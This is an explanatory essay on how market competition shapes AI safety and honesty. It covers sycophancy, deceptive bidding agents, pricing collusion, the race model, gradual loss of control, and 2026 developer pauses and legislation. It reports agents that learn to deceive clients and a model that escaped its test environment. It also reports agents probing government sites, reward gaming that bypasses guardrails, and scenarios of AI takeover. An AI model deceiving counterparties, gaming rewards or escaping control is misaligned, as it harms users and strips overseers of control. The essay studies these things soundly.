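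El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The simulated customers read only the pitches and never received the watch case, so they couldn't punish a false claim. The experiment is therefore a good test of markets where buyers can't check quality, but a poor guide to shops that accept returns. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might look up the facts and penalise made-up claims. They also found that OpenAI's service for customising models blocked training on election content, but had no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

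### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model agreed with users and flattered them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and relied on the trial results. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and started to withdraw it on 28 April.

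OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user can press thumbs-up right after reading an answer, before finding out whether the advice was good. Training on such ratings rewards what users notice immediately, and they notice flattery more easily than a subtle mistake.

If customers kept rewarding more flattery, models should have become more sycophantic over time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no such trend in the responses of 102 models from 17 companies to 60 standard messages. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one in the paper's main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported what the user was already inclined to do.

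Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much to give away. When the researchers raised the gap from 29 points to 59, participants found the AI less useful and less enjoyable. Participants also seemed less willing to use it again, but the evidence for this was weaker.

Users don't seem to want much less flattery than they already get, either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared GPT-5.4 mini's default behaviour with a version told to put accuracy first. On one standard test, the default model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time and the accurate version 54.8%. When a simulated user kept disputing their answers to factual questions, the default model was right 59.6% of the time and the accurate version 81.9%. Yet people who discussed politics with the models or got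 help with emails rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. Versions that flattered more than the default got no higher ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones.

Developers may therefore already flatter customers roughly as much as customers like, which is more than is best for accuracy. But Naveed and Fain's participants had little reason to value accuracy. The political questions had no agreed answers, and the finished emails were about equally good with either version's help. Someone whose chatbot approves a mistaken tax return would have more reason to want disagreement.

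Sycophancy may also do less harm than people expect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice from the ordinary, sycophantic model moved people with opposite inclinations closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart.

Scores from different tests of sycophancy are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research showing that a model's score can change substantially when the user phrases a claim as a question.

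### Agents that bid for work

AI agents increasingly deal with each other as well as with people. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that compete for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid to serve a client, also played by a model. The client could read the bidders' claims but not the private descriptions of their actual abilities. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

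When the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited deception, the six models in the study won an average of 6% of contracts before the rewriting and 37% afterwards, with no change in their abilities. The share of their turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 48% to 63%. More deception probably helped, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because the models had already deceived the client in at least 84% of sessions before the rewriting, when they lost nearly every contract.

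Ying and colleagues also guided some agents towards honesty and others towards deception, then tested their strategies on nine new scenarios. Qwen won every contract with its deceptive strategy but only 67% with its honest one. The researchers conclude that deception works in many settings, while honest strategies have to fit the job. But the agents guided towards honesty were not very honest. In the original scenarios, Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session under honesty guidance, compared with about 3.7 without guidance, although they made them in fewer turns.

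The client in this experiment never received the work. A real client who hires an agent for a job it can't do will often find out by the deadline, and may warn others. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a market in which agents have public ratings. An agent's rating depends on the quality of its past work:

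rating = (good work + typical rating) ÷ (good work + bad work + 1)

Here "good work" and "bad work" are running totals. In one set-up, both totals shrink by 15% before each new job is added, so recent jobs matter most. If the typical rating is 0.5, an agent with a long perfect record has a rating of 0.93, and one complete failure lowers it to 0.80. Clients in this market give ratings somewhat more weight than price, so the agent would have to cut its price by about 20% to remain as attractive as before.

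Agents in the simulation can also skip a round of bidding to train their skills. They trained more when their pay depended on the quality of each job than when they received a flat fee, and clients got better value. These agents had no opportunity to lie about their skills, so the result is about effort more than honesty. It still suggests ratings work better when bad work also costs the agent money immediately.

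### Agents that set prices and bargain

An agent can serve its owner well and still harm other people. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Fish and colleagues (2024), in which independent pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began using algorithmic pricing in 2017.

To see how this could work without an agreement, suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $6, to 100 customers a day. If they compete and both charge $7, each earns $50 a day. If both charge $10, each earns $200. A shop that charges slightly less than $10 can take all the customers and earn almost $400, but only until its rival responds. If both prices then drop to $7, the first shop gains almost $200 on the first day and loses $150 on every later day, so by the third day it is worse off.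 An agent that has learned this will leave the price at $10.

Hadfield and Koh describe another possible cause of collusion, in which pricing agents stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Making them experiment more pushes prices back towards the competitive level. Better agents should compete harder if collusion comes from poor learning, but may collude more if it comes from looking ahead.

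In Chiu and colleagues' market, by contrast, agents undercut each other when they could see the previous round's winning prices. Prices kept falling, and the agents trained less. Seeing rivals' prices can therefore lead to a price war as well as collusion.

Developers could even profit from collusion. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a developer might sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high, which they call "backdoor collusion". The firms would be satisfied with the agents, and the shoppers who paid the higher prices would have no say in which agents the firms bought.

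Owners can also choose how hard their agents bargain. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that it can help to send a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than you are. Owners can shape an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human representative's. Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game", in which owners first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. They warn that this could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade, but don't work out when that would happen.

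Suppose a deal would create $100 of gains. Two easy-going agents split the gains equally, while a tough agent gets $70 and leaves an easy-going one with $30. Two tough agents argue for so long that $30 of the gains disappears, and each gets $35. Each owner does better with a tough agent whatever the other owner chooses, so both choose one, and each gets $15 less than if both had chosen easy-going agents.

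The outcome is different if two tough agents never reach a deal. An owner who expects a tough opponent would then choose an easy-going agent, because it would get $30 and a tough one would get nothing. If neither owner can see the other's choice, in equilibrium each picks a tough agent 40% of the time, and 16% of deals fail. Tougher agents can therefore destroy some of the gains from trade, but owners have a reason to stop choosing them before all the gains are lost.

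Hadfield and Koh also point out that agents may be able to read each other's source code, which can make cooperation possible where people would cheat. But a firm may not want to reveal its agent's instructions, since the other side would learn from them how much it can demand.

### When honesty pays

A developer has more to lose from cheating if its customers come back. In the example of research reports, a careless report saves the developer $6. Suppose the developer earns $2 on each careful report and expects a customer to buy 50 more, for $100 in profit. If the customer would leave after discovering a careless report, writing one is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 6%. Cheating a customer who was never going to return is profitable however likely discovery is, unless the customer warns others or demands compensation.

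Warnings are especially effective against AI developers because a model behaves in much the same way for all its customers. If each careless report has a 1% chance of discovery, the model will write about 100 of them on average before someone notices, which saves the developer $600. If the news then drives away 1,000 customers worth $100 each, the developer loses $100,000. But customers may treat a single invented source as an honest mistake, and many will never discuss their experiences with each other.

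*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which users do notice quality. Ten simulated users asked factual questions and became more likely to return to models that had answered correctly. In one run, the most accurate model entered late and took 36% of the questions, compared with the 29% it would have received if users had divided their questions in proportion to accuracy. In another run, where it was present from the start, it ended up with 58%. Markets can therefore reward accuracy strongly, at least when users learn immediately whether each answer is right, as these users did.

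There is much less evidence that real customers leave a developer after misconduct. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update reports how many users left, and the company withdrew the update so quickly that few would have had time to leave. Customers on the marketplace OpenRouter readily switch to better models, but often to ones from the same developer. A developer that replaces a badly behaved model may therefore lose few customers.

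In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect buyers to want agents that are capable, know their preferences and act faithfully on them. They also expect strong demand for reliable information about performance, from benchmarks and word of mouth, although developers may game the benchmarks. Firms can get this information more easily than consumers can. A $5,000 test adds only 50 cents per report for a firm that buys 10,000 reports, but makes no sense for someone who buys one. Competition should therefore do most to make agents reliable and obedient in work that firms buy often and can test.

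Firms want agents that are faithful to them, but such agents need not be honest with everyone else. A firm's purchasing agent will probably report its spending accurately to the firm, which can check the figures against its bank statements. The agent may be much less honest with a supplier about the prices that competing suppliers have offered, especially if the firm doesn't expect to deal with that supplier again.

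## Forecasting whether safety survives competition

Precautions take an AI developer time and money and can reduce performance, so a safer system may lose customers to a less safe one. The added time and expense, along with any lost performance, are called the safety tax, or alignment tax. If a careful coding agent costs $11 per task and a careless one that performs equally well costs $10, the tax is $1, or 10%. If the careful agent instead fails three more tasks in every hundred, those extra failures are also part of the tax.

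On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system. If the tax is as high as it can be, making the system safe leaves it useless, so people have to choose between unsafe AI and no AI. Both writers expect real cases to fall in between.

The safety researcher Paul Christiano judges safety methods by the tax. He looks for methods that keep a system competitive, because a method protects nobody if developers who use it lose customers to developers who don't. In one of his examples, an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator with an argument its owners can't follow. They can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse every design they don't understand. Refusing is safer, but the owners give up much of what a very capable AI could do, and a rival who approves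 such designs may get ahead.

According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano sees two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can pay it, either because someone persuades them to or because they agree to pay it together. Researchers can also reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing those that are already easier to align. Reducing the tax is more dependable under competition because it requires less from the developers who care least about safety.

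The tax can even be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* predicts that researchers will find more safety techniques that improve other abilities so much that "greedy capitalists" have to adopt them. Training on human ratings is a partial example. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots useful enough to sell. But it also contributed to the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, so companies can adopt a safety technique for effects that don't make a model safer.

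### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how much safety developers would give up to finish first. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

score = capability − safety

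If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI succeeds with a probability of 70% and causes a disaster with a probability of 30%.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility towards its rivals. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then find the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium for *n* teams depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. Safety levels cannot exceed 1, and the risks below are for *µ* = 2.

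| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk with two teams, *e* = 1 | Risk with two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Risk with five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | *µ* ÷ *en* | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | its capability ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | its lead over the second team ÷ *e* | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Two teams with *e* = 1 that know nothing about capability each have a 50% chance of winning. Cutting its safety level by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. But the cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain, so both teams take full precautions. With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time, so the added risk takes away only 0.2 points instead of 0.5. The teams therefore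 keep cutting safety until a win is worth only 0.4 to them, when the gain from a further cut has also fallen to 0.2 points.

Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.65, and the stronger team wins with a 20% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team can't stay at 0.8, because its rival could win by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.5. The stronger team has to cut its level to 0.3, which equals its lead in capability, so that the rival could win only by taking no precautions at all. The risk of disaster is then 70%.

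In every version of the model, the stronger team would also have won if both teams had taken full precautions, so the teams give up safety without changing who wins.

More hostility between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

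Today's market looks most like the version with public capabilities, which is usually the riskiest when hostility is high. Anyone can look up the leading models' test scores, and the gaps between them are small, although unreleased models make the comparison less certain. The race model also describes a single race with one winner, while real developers release a new model every few months and can learn from minor accidents. In it, every precaution is a handicap, which isn't true of precautions with a negative tax. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating the real risk of disaster.

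### Losing control by degrees

The race model treats a disaster as one event. Three other forecasts describe people losing control gradually, and each relies on a different economic step.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how safe people are, and an AI that learns to lower the count might do so by discouraging victims from reporting. Christiano argues that organisations that use AI to pursue measurable results grow faster than those that hold back. In his scenario, profits and approval ratings keep rising while people understand less of what is happening, until they can no longer correct the problems. He also describes a more sudden failure, in which some systems that have learned to seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis.

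In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano agreed that such an AI is comparable to a bad employee, except in how capable it is. If AI systems want paperclips and people want to flourish, he expects some compromise, which may be very poor for people if the AI systems are much more competent.

In the researcher Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario (2021), companies automate their management because automated companies decide faster and take business from the rest. Automated mines, builders and shipping firms then trade mostly with each other, and grow until they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. If one company slows down to protect people, another takes its place, so this can happen even if every AI obeys its own company. The companies' human owners could try to take the profits or order a change, but Critch argues that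 they would no longer understand the businesses well enough to redirect them. Ely and Szentes's model, in which machines make too many machines, also suggests that prices alone may fail to stop such growth.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI does the work more cheaply, a government can fund itself by taxing AI companies, much as some states fund themselves from oil, and has less reason to listen to its citizens. The economic step in this argument, the fall in the value of human labour, has the most support of the three from standard economics. But it doesn't directly follow that people lose political power. Pensioners earn no wages, but governments still try to please them because they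 vote. The forecast therefore also requires votes to lose their force once the state no longer depends on the people who cast them.

Hanson expects less danger from this kind of failure. In a 2019 reply to Christiano on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that economists have spent decades studying principals, who delegate work, and agents, who do it. Clients already hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do. The agents exploit this advantage, but their gains are limited, partly because they compete with each other. If a client pays a lawyer $600 for work the lawyer would have done for $500, the extra $100 is called an agency rent. The client still gains if the work is worth $1,000 to them. Hanson saw no reason in this research to expect smarter agents to turn such losses into a catastrophe.

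Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research in 2020 and found that it provides very little evidence either way. Economists have rarely modelled an agent who is much more capable than the principal, and the results of existing models depend heavily on their detailed assumptions. The models also usually assume that courts will enforce contracts, which is the main point of disagreement. When courts enforce contracts, a lawyer who overcharges can take only what the client agreed to pay. If AI systems ran enough of the economy to ignore the courts, no contract would limit the loss. Hanson's argument is therefore good evidence about AI agents in a working legal system, but weak evidence about whether that system would keep working.

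### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Developers' own safety policies give the race model some support. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies share commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. But since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

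These clauses make one developer's precautions depend on another's, as in the race model. They might also discourage rivals from cutting safeguards. If a shop promises to match any lower price, its competitors have less to gain from a price cut, and a promise to match weaker safeguards could work the same way.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Three weeks later, OpenAI slowed down on its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the attack on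 Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk.

More calls for a slowdown followed in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that AI companies might have to slow down as research became more automated and monitoring less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that the companies might find it hard to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then proposed that developers admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments seek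 a global agreement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Altman replied that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

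*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps build the next one. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days and delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January.

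### Whether this confirms the race model

Developers in the race model would want binding rules. In the two-team example with public capabilities, neither team would take full precautions alone. If a rule forces both to take them, the stronger team still wins, and its risk of disaster falls from 70% to zero. The weaker team also benefits, unless it is so hostile that it doesn't care whether its rival succeeds or causes a disaster.

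But a company that only wanted to protect its lead might ask for the same rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Calls for regulation therefore fit the race model but are not strong evidence for it. Developers' behavior before any rule exists is more informative.

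The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the model, in which a developer that slows down alone only lets a rival win. But they were short. The September pause lasted 11 days, and the August one, which affected only part of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, was due to last two weeks. Both followed failures of OpenAI's own systems, and a repeat could have cost the company far more than pausing did. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Computers that aren't training a model can serve customers, so a pause may have cost OpenAI less than usual, though there is no sign that it paused for this reason.

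Anthropic's 14-day wait also causes little delay. The Straits Times reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If all of that help came from the newest model, 14 days without it would set Anthropic back about a week, and 90 days would set it back about 45 days. The actual delay is shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model. A leading model typically holds the top place in Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so Anthropic can wait 14 days alone with little risk to its lead, but it might lose the lead if it waited 90 days.

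The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that the level of AI he fears is six more generations of Claude away, so the waits would add up to 84 days at most. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

The six-week delay is harder to explain with the race model. Amodei says that no security incident prompted it. Anthropic did get some benefit from the delay, since it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price is weak evidence of the effect of one piece of news.

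Amodei explains voluntary precautions differently, as a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If he is right, competition for staff can favour safety even when competition for customers doesn't, and the race model leaves this out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic has to keep racing towards more powerful AI to set this example, which encourages its rivals to copy the racing as well as the responsible practices.

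So far, developers have voluntarily adopted precautions that were easy to take or protected the company itself, and have asked governments to require the more burdensome ones. If this continues, longer delays for safety will probably depend on a law or an agreement, unless an accident changes how developers see the risk to themselves.

### How rules change what is competitive

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people, which can turn the safer design into the cheaper one. Suppose a safe agent costs $10 per task and causes an average of $1 of harm to people other than the buyer, while a less safe one costs $7 and causes $5 of harm. If developers pay for none of the harm, the less safe agent is $3 cheaper. If they pay for all of it, the safe agent costs $11 and its rival costs $12. In general, the safe design is cheaper when

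share of the harm that developers pay for > safety tax ÷ harm avoided

which in this case is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. If victims can prove their case only half the time, liability narrows the price gap from $3 to $1 but doesn't close it.

Under the review rule, liability also gives firms that use AI more reason to keep human reviewers. This strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that control is good for business.

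Developers are least able to pay for the largest harms. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $500 billion and the developer had $100 billion in assets, it could pay for at most 20% of the harm, compared with 75% in the example. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that developers need regulation in addition to liability, and agrees that liability alone isn't enough.

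A safety standard works before the harm occurs. If the law required the safe agent's precautions, the $7 agent would disappear from the market and customers would pay $10. The standard stops a careless developer from undercutting a careful one, although the safety tax remains. A standard can also favour large developers, because the cost of tests and paperwork depends little on a company's size. A compliance bill of $20 million is 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $1 billion a year, but 40% for one that earns $50 million.

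Joint rules on the speed of development are harder to arrange, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for governments to change incentives and help with monitoring, and for companies to act collectively.

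Independent evaluators inside the companies could help enforce such an agreement, since no developer wants to wait while its rivals secretly carry on. A binding agreement depends on information about precautions, and evaluators could report whether a company is keeping its promises without revealing how strong its next model is. Withholding that detail matters because, in the race model, information about capability usually makes the race more dangerous.

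As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal law of this kind. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in September but expected slow progress. The news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they would affect costs in different ways:

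- The FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described in July as a possible first comprehensive framework, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a developer that skipped precautions might have nothing to sell.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

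None of the three would override stronger state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that federal law should override them because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. A developer that sells one model nationwide may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. This would reduce the cost of the patchwork but give that state a lot of influence over the rest of the country.

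The European Union already has binding rules. According to The Next Web, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since 2 August 2026. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. A fine of 3% is about 11 days' revenue, so a developer could still profit from breaking a rule if that kept it ahead for a few months. Losing access to European customers would usually cost it much more.

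## Conditions under which the forecast fails

Rules can make a forecast based on competition wrong, but such forecasts also fail in unregulated markets. The simplest reason is that there may be little competition.

### Weak competition

OpenAI doesn't meet Alchian's condition for survival, which was that a firm takes in more than it spends. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, so it spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million in the same quarter.

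When investors cover losses, a developer can keep selling a design that customers would abandon if they had to pay its full cost. Suppose one agent costs $12 per task to run and another, equally good, costs $8. A forecaster would expect the second to win. But if investors let the first developer charge $6, customers will choose its agent until the money runs out. OpenAI's losses don't show that it sells answers for less than it costs to generate them, since developers also spend heavily on training.

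Investors also put some pressure on AI companies. Dina reports that OpenAI has had to give investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round that it had already scaled back, while Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November. But investors bet on a company's earnings years from now, so their money can keep a design on sale long after customers have lost interest in it.

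An army may want a model that runs only on its own computers and never refuses an order, and its government can pay for that model out of taxes. If there is one buyer and the contract is secret, a forecaster has very little to compare.

The most capable models may have no customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that people there are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

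A forecaster can still treat the developer as the buyer, since it pays for the computing and uses the results. A developer that wants faster research will care much more about how well a model runs experiments than about its politeness. The developer also bears some of the damage when a model escapes from a test. But its managers could make the same mistake for years if no customer is free to leave. Mills also describes an intermediate case, in which companies give outsiders access through products for science, mathematics and office work. Customers would then judge the product without seeing how the model behaves elsewhere.

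Competition is much stronger among the models that anyone can buy. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. The number of companies making models rose from 43 to 85 that year, though most of the new ones made open-weight models and the number of closed developers barely changed. At least 90% of tokens went to models well below the best available, so a forecast about ordinary AI products can hold even if competition between the leaders is weak.

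### Early leads that last

A forecast from competition can fail when a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because knowing supply and demand isn't enough to predict the winner. The economist Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, introduced this problem with the example of cars arriving on an island with no traffic rules. Drivers don't mind which side of the road they use, as long as everyone else uses it too. They will soon settle on one side, but nobody can predict which, because it may depend on what the first few drivers happen to do.

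The winner can also be the worse design. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces an example from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Technology A is worth more at first, but B improves faster as people adopt it:

| Number of previous adopters | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
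| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter picks A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 4. Everyone afterwards does the same, because B still has no users and its value stays at 4. After 90 adoptions, the next person gets 19 from A, but would have got 31 from B if the first 90 had chosen it.

Arthur assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technology. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1995 that an owner of B could sell it at a loss until it caught up. How much this costs depends on when the owner starts. An owner who starts at the beginning has to cover a gap of 6, which shrinks by 0.3 with each new user, so B catches up after 20 users at a total cost of 63. If A already has 90 users, the owner has to subsidise 50 users, at a total cost of about 380.

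Investors who cover losses can keep a worse design on sale, but they can also help a better one overtake an early leader. To do that, they need to know how good the later design will become, and Puffert points out that people rarely have such foresight about new technologies.

The best-known example of an early lead is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains that the keyboard's inventor rearranged the keys to stop the metal type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. Later machines avoided the problem, and some had a more sensible layout, but touch typing began on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Typists then learned QWERTY because most offices had it, which gave offices more reason to buy it. Because manufacturers could change their keys cheaply and typists could not easily change their habits, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY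 too between 1895 and 1905.

David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to the newer Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed some of the evidence for Dvorak was dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. So QWERTY may have won by accident without being much worse than Dvorak.

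In AI, a similar accident delayed neural networks by decades. Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available computers and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers invented most of the parts of deep neural networks between 1963 and 1989, but ordinary processors were bad at the arithmetic the networks needed. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at it. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. A forecaster who compared costs in 1990 would probably have bet on hand-written rules, and would have looked right for about 20 years.

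Chip makers now design for neural networks, and this could hold back alternatives to neural networks. Hooker notes that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million to develop and makes economic sense only if it is used for more than three years, so makers prefer to design for models that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. These models might be better in the long run but lack efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence chips too, because writing software for a new kind of chip before it is widely available helps create a market for it.

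An early lead could also protect a design worth keeping, such as models that write out their reasoning. Today's chips, software and training data all suit these models, so developers would probably switch to a design that reasons without text only if it were much better.

### Motives that sales can't reveal

Suppose a developer trains two models. One has learned to do what its users want. The other has learned to get high ratings, and does what users want because that usually works. Both give the same answers wherever someone checks, so customers have no reason to prefer either. But the second might fake the result of a task that nobody will check.

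By the Price equation, selection doesn't change how common a trait is if the trait has no effect on sales. Any change has to come from differences between one generation of models and the next, which arise mainly in training. If a training method produces the trait in 70% of attempts, about 70% of the models on sale will have it. If developers switch to a method that produces it in 40% of attempts, the share falls to 40%, even though customers' preferences haven't changed.

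Training can produce either model because it adjusts the weights to earn more reward on the training tasks, and many sets of weights can earn the same reward. The result depends on the examples, what the reward measures and what the model had already learned. Mills reports that more capable models become better at gaming their rewards, and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating raises their score.

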